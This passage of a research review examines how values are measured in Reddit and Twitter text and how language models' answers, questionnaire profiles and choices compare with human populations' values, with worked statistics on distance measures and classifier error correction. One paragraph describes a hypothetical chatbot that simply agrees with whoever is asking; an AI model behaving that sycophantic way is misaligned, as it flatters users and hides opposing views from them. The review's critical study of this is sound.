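These figures leave out people who only read. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, cites a rule of thumb that about 90 per cent of users never contribute. If that held for American Reddit users, about 2.6 per cent of adults would write comments there, and about 0.5 per cent would write most of the comments.

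Some forums are less dominated by a few people. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), 89,346 people posted an average of 1.53 times each, and first-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts. That study counted posts, whereas the Reddit-wide figures count comments, which may explain some of the difference.

Borenstein's scores are averages over posts, so people who post more have more influence on them. Averaging each person's posts first would give every author equal weight, though it would still leave out people who only read. Pew can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting respondents by gender, race and education, but researchers using Reddit usually don't know these facts about the people who post.

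However, unrepresentative users can't be the whole explanation, because the state forums have them too. If Reddit attracts young men in every state, it may distort every state's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The distortion probably varies more between countries. Reddit is mainstream in the United States, but its users in Peru or Indonesia may be a much more unusual group. China blocks Reddit, so people who post there in Chinese either live abroad or get around the block.

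Repeating the state test across countries would help separate these causes. Researchers could correlate countries' relevance scores for tradition with their religiosity in national surveys. A correlation near .6 would mean that neither translation nor unrepresentative users had ruined the scores. The problem would then more likely be the questionnaire data, or the difference between discussing a value and rating it highly.

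### Geolocated tweets and collectivism

Borenstein and colleagues say an earlier Twitter study found no correlation with survey data, but that study reports moderate correlations. Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation*, used 1.5 billion geolocated tweets from six million Americans to measure collectivism and individualism, which are not Schwartz values. Collectivism stresses the importance of the community, and individualism stresses the rights and concerns of each person.

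The researchers began with two short lists of words from a psychologist. The collectivism list included "duties", "sacrifice" and "obedience", and the individualism list included "humanity", "equity" and "diversity". A program added words with similar meanings, then removed rare words and any word whose frequency across counties did not correlate with that of the other words on its list. This step removed "community" from the collectivism list, as well as "benefit", which often refers to a fundraising event.

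They compared the scores for each state with four indicators of collectivism: an earlier ranking of the states, the share of households with both older people and children, religiosity, and a measure of favouring one's own group. A good collectivism score should correlate positively with these indicators and a good individualism score negatively. The table shows the averages over the four indicators.

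| Method | Collectivism score | Individualism score |
|---|---|---|
| Final word lists | .405 | −.531 |
| The psychologist's words alone | −.198 | −.506 |
| GPT-3.5, labelling 2,000 tweets per state | −.042 | −.113 |

The psychologist's list of collectivism words correlated with the survey results in the wrong direction until the program expanded and pruned it. The words an expert associates with a value may therefore have little to do with the writing of people who live by it. GPT-3.5's poor result is weak evidence about current language models, because they are much stronger and GPT-3.5 labelled only a tiny sample of the tweets.

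The final correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Havaldar and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for adding words and five for removing them, and chose those that agreed best with the same four indicators. The choice of setting for removing words made little difference, which lessens this concern. A stricter test would have chosen the settings using some states and scored them on the rest.

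The comparison also can't show that the lists measure collectivism specifically. Religion, income and city life vary together across the United States, so a list that detected any one of them would correlate with the others. The individualism score, for example, correlates at .431 with household income, which the researchers did not control for in the main comparison. Some of the indicators are also noisy. The latest World Values Survey, one of the sources, averaged 52 participants per state, so an estimate that half a state's residents hold some view has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

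These results make it harder to explain the missing country correlations by the fact that social media users in general are unrepresentative. Twitter users are also unrepresentative, particularly those who share their location, yet their words reflect some regional differences. But both successes come from one country, where most text is in one language and regional differences in religion are large, so they don't show that the same methods can rank countries on ten values.

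### The same people's tweets and survey answers

People may also present themselves differently online. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,129 Americans' tweets with their own survey answers. Because the same people produced both, differences between Twitter users and other people can't explain a mismatch. The study covers opinions about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines, which are narrower than Schwartz's values. The same-author comparisons that use word counts are closer evidence about those values.

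The researchers used a repeated survey in which 14 per cent of respondents gave a Twitter handle. About half of the valid accounts had ever sent a tweet. The researchers chose similar numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral respondents on each subject, and a similar mix of frequent and infrequent tweeters. Two of them then read each tweet and judged whether its author was for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements.

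The readers almost never identified people who were neutral in the survey. On vaccines, 44 per cent of the respondents with valid Twitter handles were neutral, so anyone judging public opinion from the tweets would have missed a large undecided group. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds, and that Twitter discourages them from expressing doubts.

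Among people who took a side in the survey, readers' judgements that someone was against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or for Trump, matched the person's survey answer more than 90 per cent of the time. But about 30 per cent of those judged to favour masks or vaccines had opposed them in the survey, and about 25 per cent of those judged to be against Trump had supported him.

Those error rates partly reflect the sampling. If the sample had equal numbers of supporters and opponents of masks, and readers recognised nearly all the supporters, a 30 per cent error rate among those labelled supporters means that readers mistook about 43 per cent of opponents for supporters. Among all the respondents who gave a valid Twitter handle and answered the questions on masks, 66 per cent favoured them and 15 per cent opposed them. With that mix and the same rate of mistakes, only about 9 per cent of those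 labelled supporters would be opponents, but readers would still seriously undercount opponents.

Some people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet. For example, many vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some of the people who posted them had earlier been reluctant. But people's answers to two surveys agreed with each other more often than their tweets agreed with their survey answers, however much time had passed. In most of the clear mismatches, people looked more liberal on Twitter than in the survey. The researchers note that Twitter leaned left at the time, which may have affected what people were willing to say there.

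Tweets can also be hard to interpret. For example, parents who complained about teaching their children at home often supported the lockdowns that had closed the schools. For 61 per cent of lockdown tweets, neither reader was very confident, and their agreement on these tweets was only .40 (Krippendorff's alpha). A classifier that treats a complaint as opposition would misread values in the same way.

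Borenstein and colleagues cite this study as a precedent for finding no correlation between countries. It supports their view that online behaviour differs from survey answers, but it also found substantial agreement on several opinions, so it gives no reason to expect a correlation of zero.

A newer dataset, from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), would allow a similar comparison for values. Participants from different countries answered 21 Schwartz items twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture, and also described both sets of values in their own words. Researchers could score these descriptions and compare them with the same person's answers, so differences between posters and respondents would not affect the comparison. A good match would not validate the Reddit scores, however, because people describing their values on request may write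 quite differently from people arguing on a forum.

### What members want from their communities

A Schwartz profile could match a survey of a forum's members perfectly and still omit much of what they care about in the forum. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2024), in *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, asked 212 members of 627 subreddits to describe in their own words their values for those communities, and sorted 1,481 answers into 29 subcategories within nine broad categories.

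A larger survey used a slightly modified version of the nine categories. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, recruited 2,769 Reddit users through advertisements, messages and a forum for survey volunteers. For up to three of their subreddits, members ranked nine values by importance:

- the quality of the content
- its variety
- the diversity of the people
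- the trustworthiness of people and information
- members' engagement with one another
- inclusion and the ability to contribute
- the size of the community
- democracy, meaning members' influence on moderators' decisions
- safety from offensive or harassing behaviour

Members also rated the current state of each value and said whether they wanted more or less emphasis on it. Unlike a collection of posts, such a survey can include people who read a forum but never write in it.

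The answers cover 2,151 subreddits, but Weld and colleagues compared only those with at least 15 responses. Since the 2,769 respondents could each describe at most three subreddits, no more than 553 subreddits could have reached that number, and the true figure is probably much lower.

Members of the same forum often disagreed, and they disagreed 47.4 per cent more about safety than about other values. Moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7 per cent less democratic than other members did. A single profile for a forum does not show these differences, whether it comes from a survey or from posts.

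Some of the nine values resemble Schwartz's, as inclusion and diversity resemble tolerance, and safety sounds like security. But Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, while these members were describing how they wanted one forum to work. Someone who cares little about security in life may want strict rules against harassment in a support group, and someone devoted to equality may still prefer a small forum where everyone knows the subject. Size and variety of content don't clearly fit any of the ten values, but this doesn't show that Schwartz's list of life goals is incomplete.

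Goyal and colleagues used "value" in yet another sense. They had GPT-4o explain why Reddit comments were popular, then grouped the model's keywords into 64 values for comments from 2016 and 72 for comments from 2022. Humour and being relatable appeared in at least 60 of the 80 forums in both years. Less common values included nostalgia, clarity, accuracy and inclusivity. A few of the values, such as helpfulness and empathy, are close to benevolence, but many are qualities of a good comment and don't necessarily show what people want from life.

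Two people checked 160 of the comments and found that 77 per cent of the values GPT-4o had named were present. The model's standard for approval also differed from that of the forums' members. It named no value for 135 popular comments, most often because it classed the language as offensive, though members had upvoted them.

The same study reports that existing models of prosocial behaviour missed 82 per cent of the values on average. Those models measure supportiveness, agreement and politeness and are not Schwartz classifiers, so the figure does not measure how many of the values a Schwartz classifier would miss.

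The failure rate also depends heavily on the definition of failure. Goyal and colleagues combined the three measures into one score and called a comment highly prosocial if it scored more than one standard deviation above the average. They counted a value as captured if at least 25 per cent of the comments expressing it were highly prosocial. Fourteen of the 64 values met this threshold in 2016 and ten of the 72 did in 2022, so the failure rates were 78 and 86 per cent, an average of 82 per cent.

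If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about 16 per cent of comments would count as highly prosocial. A value unrelated to politeness or support, such as humour, would therefore normally fail. The result is good evidence that people upvote comments for many reasons besides kindness, but not that the models are bad at detecting kindness.

Comments can't show everything members want. The values Goyal and colleagues extracted covered 11 of the 29 subcategories in Weld's taxonomy. Many of the others, such as those about a community's size or its moderators, are hard to infer from a single comment, so it is better to ask members about them.

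A forum's rules also affect the text that a Schwartz classifier scores. GPT-4o did not identify guidance as a value in popular comments in r/depression, where the rules discourage giving advice. Members who want to help one another have to do so in other ways, so a classifier trained to recognise benevolence from helpful advice could underestimate how much they care.

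## How to compare a system's outputs with a population's values

To show that a chatbot's answers reflect a population's values, a researcher needs a sample of its answers, data from that population, and a measure that works on both. Much of the thinking about these comparisons comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems represent people who disagree. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely as a chosen group of people to give each answer to a prompt. If 30 per cent of the group would defend Sunday closing, about 30 per cent of the model's answers should defend it too. They distinguish this from setting out all the reasonable views in one answer, and from adopting a particular viewpoint on request.

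### Why compare text with text

Researchers mostly test distributional pluralism with surveys because, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), surveys let them compare a model's answer probabilities with a population's responses. But people seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. They encounter the values expressed in its replies to everyday questions, such as how to settle a quarrel with a sister or what to write to a landlord.

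A model's questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to what it writes for users. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 language models for authoritarian attitudes and found that the models endorsed them much more often in questionnaires than in realistic writing tasks about politics. The researchers note that the writing tasks may have offered fewer opportunities to express these attitudes. Even so, anyone who relied on the questionnaires would have overestimated how much authoritarian content users see.

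Comparing a system's text with people's questionnaires also mixes the difference between the system and the people with the difference between writing and answering questions. The New Zealand students whom Fischer and colleagues studied wrote about achievement more than their ratings would suggest, so a program that wrote like them would appear to overemphasise achievement if researchers compared its text with those ratings. Text and questionnaires also diverged across 32 countries, where Reddit scores had no relation to questionnaire scores.

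Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, avoided this problem by giving people and models the same task. They recruited people in 14 language groups to write morals for the same 14 stories, with three people per story in each language. They then asked language models to answer as native speakers from the same countries. They applied the same Schwartz labelling to the 588 human morals and 392 model morals, so any difference between the two sets comes from the morals or from how the labelling handles them.

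### Why matching people's writing may be the wrong goal

A system that matches a population's writing may over-represent the values of the members who write most. Suppose 20 of a forum's 100 members favour tradition and write eight posts each, while the other 80 oppose it and write one each. Two-thirds of the posts favour tradition, although only a fifth of the members do. Giving every author equal weight would correct this.

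The same problem affects systems built from community text. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate model for each community and weights the models by, for example, the proportions of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. The result can be wrong even if the weights are right, because the method assumes that each model represents its whole community well. This assumption is hard to test, and a model trained on posts has learned only from members who post.

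People may also want a system to behave differently from how they write. Someone who argues fiercely with neighbours online may still prefer a calm assistant. People's held values, or their answers to direct questions about the system, are better evidence of what they want from it than their writing is. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their own values, one from a Schwartz questionnaire and one from a language model's reading of their chats, without knowing which was which. The two sets of scores correlated at about .58, and 75 per cent of participants thought the questionnaire represented them better. The model was at a disadvantage because the chats had never touched on some of the values.

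Reflecting a population's values does not make a system right. If a fifth of a population despises a minority, a distributionally pluralistic model will express contempt in about a fifth of its relevant answers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the outputs no longer match the population.

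Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. For example, a program that stands in for the public to test a survey should match the public's answers, while a tool for public debate might give neglected arguments more space than their share of support would justify.

These objections limit what a match would prove, but they do not make questionnaires a better measure of what a system writes. Expressed values are the right thing to measure when claiming that a system's outputs resemble a population's writing. Claiming that the system serves the population's values also requires evidence about the values people hold, and an argument that the system ought to follow those values.

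### Whose values, and on which questions

The result depends on the reference population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, domain experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates, and comparing the same outputs with each could give a different result. A sample of American Reddit posts is a poor reference for a chatbot used mainly in Kenya, however carefully researchers label the posts.

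Text collected as human writing may also include writing by machines. Wu and Piper replaced about 12 per cent of the morals they had collected because these were too similar to model outputs. People may have written some of the replaced ones, so the filter could have exaggerated the difference between people and models. But Wu and Piper's similarity comparisons led to the same conclusions when they put the discarded morals back.

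A model can match a population's overall figures and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose an answer. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50 per cent exactly.

A chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking could also match the overall figures. If half its users favour tradition and half oppose it, its answers as a whole would have the same split, yet no user would see an opposing view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing a system's outputs across all users from its outputs to a person who has expressed a particular view. Researchers can check for this problem by sending the same question with different opinions attached.

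Comparing smaller groups reveals more of these errors, but smaller groups are harder to measure. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people favour a value, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 40, it is about 15 points. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each group and checking questions on which groups agree, because a model may exaggerate the differences between groups.

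Topics have to match as well. Suppose tradition appears in 20 per cent of texts about family and in none about software, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. If half the human posts concern family but only a tenth of the chatbot's conversations do, and the rest concern software, tradition will appear in 10 per cent of the posts and 2 per cent of the conversations. That gap comes entirely from the difference in topics, and researchers can remove it by giving people and the chatbot the same prompts. If that is impossible, they can compare the two sources topic by topic and give each topic the same weight in both totals.

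A difference in length can also produce a false difference in values. If each sentence has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning tradition, independently of the others, a two-sentence post has about a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, and a fifteen-sentence answer has about a 54 per cent chance. Comparing short Reddit posts with a chatbot's long answers would therefore make the chatbot appear more concerned with every value. Asking for answers of similar length would help, as would scoring single sentences.

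Researchers need to record stance as well as relevance. A chatbot might mention tradition as often as people do, and the relevance scores would then match perfectly, even if the chatbot were always respectful and half the human mentions were complaints.

### The same average with a different spread

Researchers often compare average answers to find which group a model most resembles, but Sorensen and colleagues advise comparing whole distributions. In this invented example, texts about tradition score −1 if they are hostile to it, 0 if neutral and +1 if favourable. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

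| Source | Hostile | Neutral | Favourable | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | .89 |
| System A | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | .32 |
| System B | 20% | 20% | 60% | +.40 | .80 |

The people in the population are sharply divided. System A's average matches theirs exactly, but nearly all of its outputs are neutral. System B's outputs lean towards tradition but include both sides. Which system is closer to the population depends on the measure.

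Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

System A: ½ × (.35 + .70 + .35) = .70

System B: ½ × (.20 + 0 + .20) = .20

This measure is the share of a system's outputs that would have to change category to match the human posts. System B is much closer by this measure, although its average differs from the human average.

Total variation treats a change from hostile to neutral the same as a change from hostile to favourable. Wasserstein distance also counts how far scores have to move. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used a version of it to compare 106 language models with about 95,000 survey respondents. If the scores for a single value are roughly bell-shaped, it becomes:

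distance² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

This gives .33 for System A and .17 for System B, but it is only a rough guide because the scores in the table aren't bell-shaped. All of System A's distance comes from its spread, and nearly all of System B's comes from its average. System A therefore needs more varied outputs, while System B needs less support for tradition. Zhang and colleagues attributed about 92 per cent of the squared distance between models and people to differences in their averages.

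A model can have a small overall distance from a population and still fail in an important way. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70, 20 and 10 per cent of a group choose three different answers, and a model gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. The total variation distance is only .10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses. They recommend reporting such omissions alongside the overall distance.

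Two random samples of 100 posts from the human population in the table would typically be about .08 apart in total variation, just by chance. Researchers can estimate this baseline by randomly splitting the human data in half and comparing the halves. If a system is no further from the human data than the halves are from each other, it matches the population as closely as the data can show.

### When a classifier makes different mistakes on each source

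A classifier may make more mistakes on one source than on the other, which can make a comparison unfair even when both sides use the same classifier. Suppose tradition appears in 10 per cent of human posts and 10 per cent of a model's outputs, and the classifier finds 70 per cent of these cases in both. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other human posts but 15 per cent of the other model outputs, perhaps because it labels the model's formal courtesy as respect for custom. It would then report tradition in 11.5 per cent of human posts and 20.5 per cent of model outputs, although the true rates are equal.

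In 1,000 human posts, the classifier correctly flags 70 of the 100 that concern tradition and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so the apparent share is 11.5 per cent. In 1,000 model outputs, it again makes 70 correct flags but 135 false ones, so the apparent share is 20.5 per cent. Tradition therefore appears nearly twice as common in the model's outputs as in the human posts, although its true share is 10 per cent in both.

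If researchers know the error rates, they can undo the distortion. Let p be the true share, q the apparent share, s the detection rate (the share of true cases that the classifier flags) and f the false-positive rate. The classifier's flags are its correct ones plus its false ones:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

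This is (.115 − .05) ÷ (.70 − .05) = .10 for the human posts and (.205 − .15) ÷ (.70 − .15) = .10 for the model outputs. The method has long been used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Einwiller and colleagues applied it to their counts of authoritarian answers.

The correction works only with the right error rates for each source. It is tempting to measure them once, on human posts, and use them for both:

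| | Human posts | Model outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% | none |
| Apparent share | 11.5% | 20.5% | 9 points |
| Corrected with each source's own error rates | 10% | 10% | none |
| Corrected with the human-post rates for both | 10% | 23.8% | 13.8 points |

Correcting with the borrowed rates makes the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example in which language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. With one of the graders, s − f was .09 for one model's answers and .38 for the other's. Sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident but wrong result, favouring the less accurate model.

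Researchers sometimes apply error rates measured on one kind of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, corrected its results for pairs of human reviews using error rates from a labelled sample that contained no such pairs. The researchers describe the assumption that the rates apply to these pairs as plausible but untested.

Even small error rates distort the measured shares of rare values such as humility. In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the content of interest makes up 0.1 per cent of a collection. If a classifier finds 90 per cent of that content and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, the measured share is nearly double the true one.

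### How much text people need to label

To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of texts from each source, including texts the classifier did not flag, without seeing its output. Ideally, they would also not know whether a person or a model wrote each text. A random sample of 500 texts from either source in the example would contain about 50 that concern tradition and 450 that don't.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected share. If the unlabelled collection is very large, it simplifies to:

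variance = [(1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

Here m₁ is the number of labelled texts that concern the value and m₀ the number that don't. With 500 labelled texts from each source, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 3.4 points for human posts and 5.9 for model outputs. The gap between the two shares would have to reach about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

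The division by (s − f)² makes the corrected estimate very imprecise when the classifier is weak. In one of Einwiller and colleagues' tests, a model's corrected rate of authoritarian answers was 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 100. The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a real share. If the apparent share of tradition in the model outputs were 12 per cent, below the false-positive rate of 15 per cent, the corrected share would be −5 per cent. Such a result can show at most that the value is rare or that the error rates are wrong.

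With a random sample, there is a simpler option. The 500 labels already show how common tradition is, with a margin of about 2.6 points, so the corrected classifier is less precise than ignoring the classifier altogether. PPI++, a method that Fiedler found more dependable, starts from the labelled share and uses the classifier only to adjust it:

estimate = labelled share + λ × (flag rate in all texts − flag rate in labelled texts)

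The weight λ is larger when the classifier agrees more closely with the labels. In the example, this weighting would reduce the margins to about 2.1 points for human posts and 2.4 for model outputs. Even then, millions of classified texts add only a little information to the 500 labels from each source.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when researchers have to use one labelled sample for many collections, such as a chatbot's outputs in successive weeks. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased if a value becomes more or less common, as long as the error rates don't change. Updating the chatbot could change those rates, so researchers would need to label some new outputs after each update.

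Readers often see different values in the same post, so a different panel of labelers could produce a different "true" share, and therefore a different corrected share. If the claim is about how a particular population would see the outputs, people from that population should label both sources.

Replacing human labels with a language model's labels does not remove this dependence. In Wu and Piper's study, GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 36 per cent of the human morals, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in only 5 per cent. Both found values more often in the models' morals than in the human ones, so the direction of that difference is more credible than either set of percentages. But two labelling models can share a bias, for example if both detect a value more easily when a text names it. Checking for a shared bias would require human labels on both sets of morals.

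## What studies of language models and social media feeds have measured

Researchers have measured the values in social media feeds and estimated those of language models from questionnaire answers, choices between actions, free text and real conversations. These methods often produce different profiles, even for the same model. Only some studies measured people in the same way, mostly with questionnaires or multiple-choice questions, so there is little direct evidence on how models' ordinary writing compares with a population's.

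### Models answering questionnaires written for people

Researchers most often measure a language model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. They use Schwartz's theory for this more than any other theory of values, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-portrait questionnaire to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. All three favoured self-transcendence. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for portraits of self-transcendence as for portraits of openness to change. DeepSeek rated self-enhancement lower than the other two did, which Segerer links to collectivism in Chinese culture.

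The evidence for that link is weak. Only seven portraits measure self-enhancement. DeepSeek's estimated odds of giving them a higher rating were about an eighth of those expected from its other answers, but the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to nine-tenths. Segerer does not state how many times each model answered, did not reword the questions, and had no human sample.

The models' explanations suggest a simpler cause, which is that they may differ mainly in how they interpret "like me". DeepSeek and Gemini described themselves in much the same way but chose different ratings. DeepSeek did not identify with someone who wants to impress others, and explained, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also disclaimed any personal desire, but it chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers judge its performance.

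Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the same questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and found little sign of a difference between the two countries' models. The models generally ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. Gemini differed most from the others, correlating with them at .70 on average, while every pair without Gemini correlated above .85. Language also made little difference, since each model's English and Chinese profiles correlated at .95 or more.

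Huang and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 47 Americans, whose average profile correlated at .91 with the models' average. This is a weak test, because most groups of people rank the values similarly. The wording also differed. The models received five versions of the instructions, including one that asked how well each portrait matched "my approach" and one that stated that the test measured Schwartz's values.

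Scores varied by about 9 per cent across the five versions, or roughly 0.4 of a point on a rating of 4. Other researchers have found larger effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models' answers to an opinion survey changed greatly when the researchers changed the direction of the answer options or the response format. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that value scores are unreliable if they change drastically when the question's meaning stays the same.

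*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared chat models with 84 people. Both the models and the people changed their answers on euthanasia and religious freedom but were consistent on women's rights and income inequality.

Repeating a questionnaire is easy with a language model. For *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), researchers gave the 57-item version of the questionnaire to six models 300 times each, using five prompts. But *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural leanings and found stability statistics for only three.

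Didenko and colleagues then tested twenty models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two axes, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. The models chose between two defensible actions in each scenario. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale when the researchers changed features such as the topic or the model's assigned role, but the order of the models stayed much the same. Researchers can therefore say that one model is more secular than another, but not that a model matches the people of a country, because that depends on the score itself.

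Zhang and colleagues took a large human sample from the World Values Survey, which does not use Schwartz's portraits. They therefore used a majority vote among five language models to label each survey question with the values it concerned, out of Schwartz's ten. All five models assigned stimulation and conformity to a question about how important friends are in one's life, although the obvious answer by Schwartz's definitions is benevolence. The researchers treat unanimous votes as the most trustworthy, so their procedure would not catch this mistake. If models and people answer the same questions, a wrong label does less harm to the overall comparison than to any claim about a particular value.

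*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) provides a better reference for American users, with 57-item questionnaires from a nationally representative sample of 959 people. To get targets for personalising models, the researchers then selected the 152 most divergent profiles, eight for each refined value. This subset covers the range of people's values well but no longer represents the population.

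The human values used as a reference can also change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards openness and self-enhancement, the values with a personal focus. To measure people repeatedly, the researchers split the 57 items into three short forms, whose scores correlated at .88 to .97 with the full questionnaire. These correlations are inflated because each form makes up a third of the full questionnaire. If the shift is real, researchers who survey people just after they have used a chatbot may find a closer or worse match than they would have found a week earlier.

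### Values in text that models write

In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), an early attempt to score a model's writing, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl gave ChatGPT prompts naming 17 of the refined values and counted words from the Personal Values Dictionary in its answers. For all 17, words for the matching basic value were the most frequent. The tradition prompts, for example, produced 208 tradition words, with universalism next at 105. The margin was smallest for interpersonal conformity, with 79 conformity words and 67 universalism words.

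ChatGPT writes about a value in roughly the words that the dictionary lists for it. This is weak evidence of its priorities, because the prompts set the subject. Prompts about other values produced an average of 61 self-direction words each, but only 7 tradition words. ChatGPT may favor independence over custom, but the gap could also arise because self-direction has the dictionary's longest word list. The counts also cover only ChatGPT, and people answering the same prompts might show the same gap.

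Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) made a closer comparison with human writing by asking language models to rewrite constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic threads. People then annotated the values in the comments. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary, the rewrites expressed less conservation and more benevolence and universalism than the originals. Topic cannot explain the change, because each rewrite has the same topic as its original. For example, someone who defends a Muslim neighbour by appealing to the town's traditions might get back a comment about empathy. The result applies to a narrow kind of writing, but it is evidence that models can alter the values in a person's text when asked only to improve it.

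When a program does the scoring, the result depends heavily on which program is used. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 configurations of openly available models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.6, using 5,144 situations that covered everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts over AI policy. It scored the models' free-form answers in several ways, four of which appear below. The study included no human answers for comparison.

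| Scoring method | Answers given at least one value | Answers given several values |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, applied to extracted statements | 53% | 26% |
| DeBERTa, averaged over sentences | 97% | 1% |
| DeBERTa, applied to the whole answer | 97% | 13% |
| FULCRA | 97% | 96% |

ValueLlama found no value in nearly half of the answers, while FULCRA found several in almost every one. Scoring whole answers instead of sentences with the same DeBERTa classifier changed the leading value in 18 per cent of cases. ValueLlama and the sentence-based DeBERTa classifier agreed on the leading value in only 31 per cent of cases.

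Three people also labelled 200 of the answers, with an agreement (kappa) of .42. FULCRA came closest to their majority labels, with an F1 of .81, but on only 91 answers. DeBERTa, applied to extracted statements, reached .63 on all 200. Because these scores come from different sets of answers, the gap could be smaller or larger if both were tested on the same set.

Adding more scoring models doesn't guarantee a better label, because models make some of the same mistakes. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov and colleagues had twenty models label 1,000 texts. For 62 of them, at least half of the models replaced the reference value with another in one of six recurring ways, so a majority vote could easily repeat these errors.

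The STONIC experiment also exposed a deeper problem, which is that two ways of identifying the values in a response barely agreed. One of the experiment's four sets of situations comes from *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark that links each possible response to the questionnaire profiles of people who found it close to their own thinking. A response counts towards security if people who value security tend to identify with it. Chetvergov and colleagues compared these links with the values their scoring programs found in the text, and the typical correlation was near zero for every program.

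Both measures could be right, because the first concerns the values of people who like a response and the second concerns the values the response expresses. "Check that the doors are locked" is plainly about security, but it may appeal equally to people who care a lot about safety and people who don't. A benchmark that predicts people's questionnaire scores well may therefore be a poor guide to the values readers see in a chatbot's answers.

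### What models say they value and what they choose

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with their answers about which actions they would take, using 14,784 actions that were each informed by one of Schwartz's values. The two aligned poorly, and the size of the gap varied with the value, the culture and the topic. Didenko and colleagues cite similar work in which models' stated values correlated at less than .3 with their behavior in a donation task.

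Huang and colleagues also ran the same kind of comparison on people. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit forums on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote one possible action per value for every request, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Nine of the ten models answered all the questions, and Grok 4 answered a tenth of them. The 47 people answered about 107 questions each.

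The values behind the models' choices correlated with their questionnaire profiles at .32 on average, compared with .41 for people. Huang and colleagues conclude that both models and people have a gap between knowing and acting. However, with only ten values in a profile, a single correlation has to reach about .63 to be statistically significant. These figures seem to compare average profiles, so they don't show that people are more consistent than models. They also leave the size of both gaps very uncertain.

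The models made very similar choices, with every pair correlating at .99 or higher. The models' average also correlated at .99 with the people's average, while correlations between individual people ranged from −.79 to .98. The researchers take this as evidence that training has given models from different countries nearly the same values.

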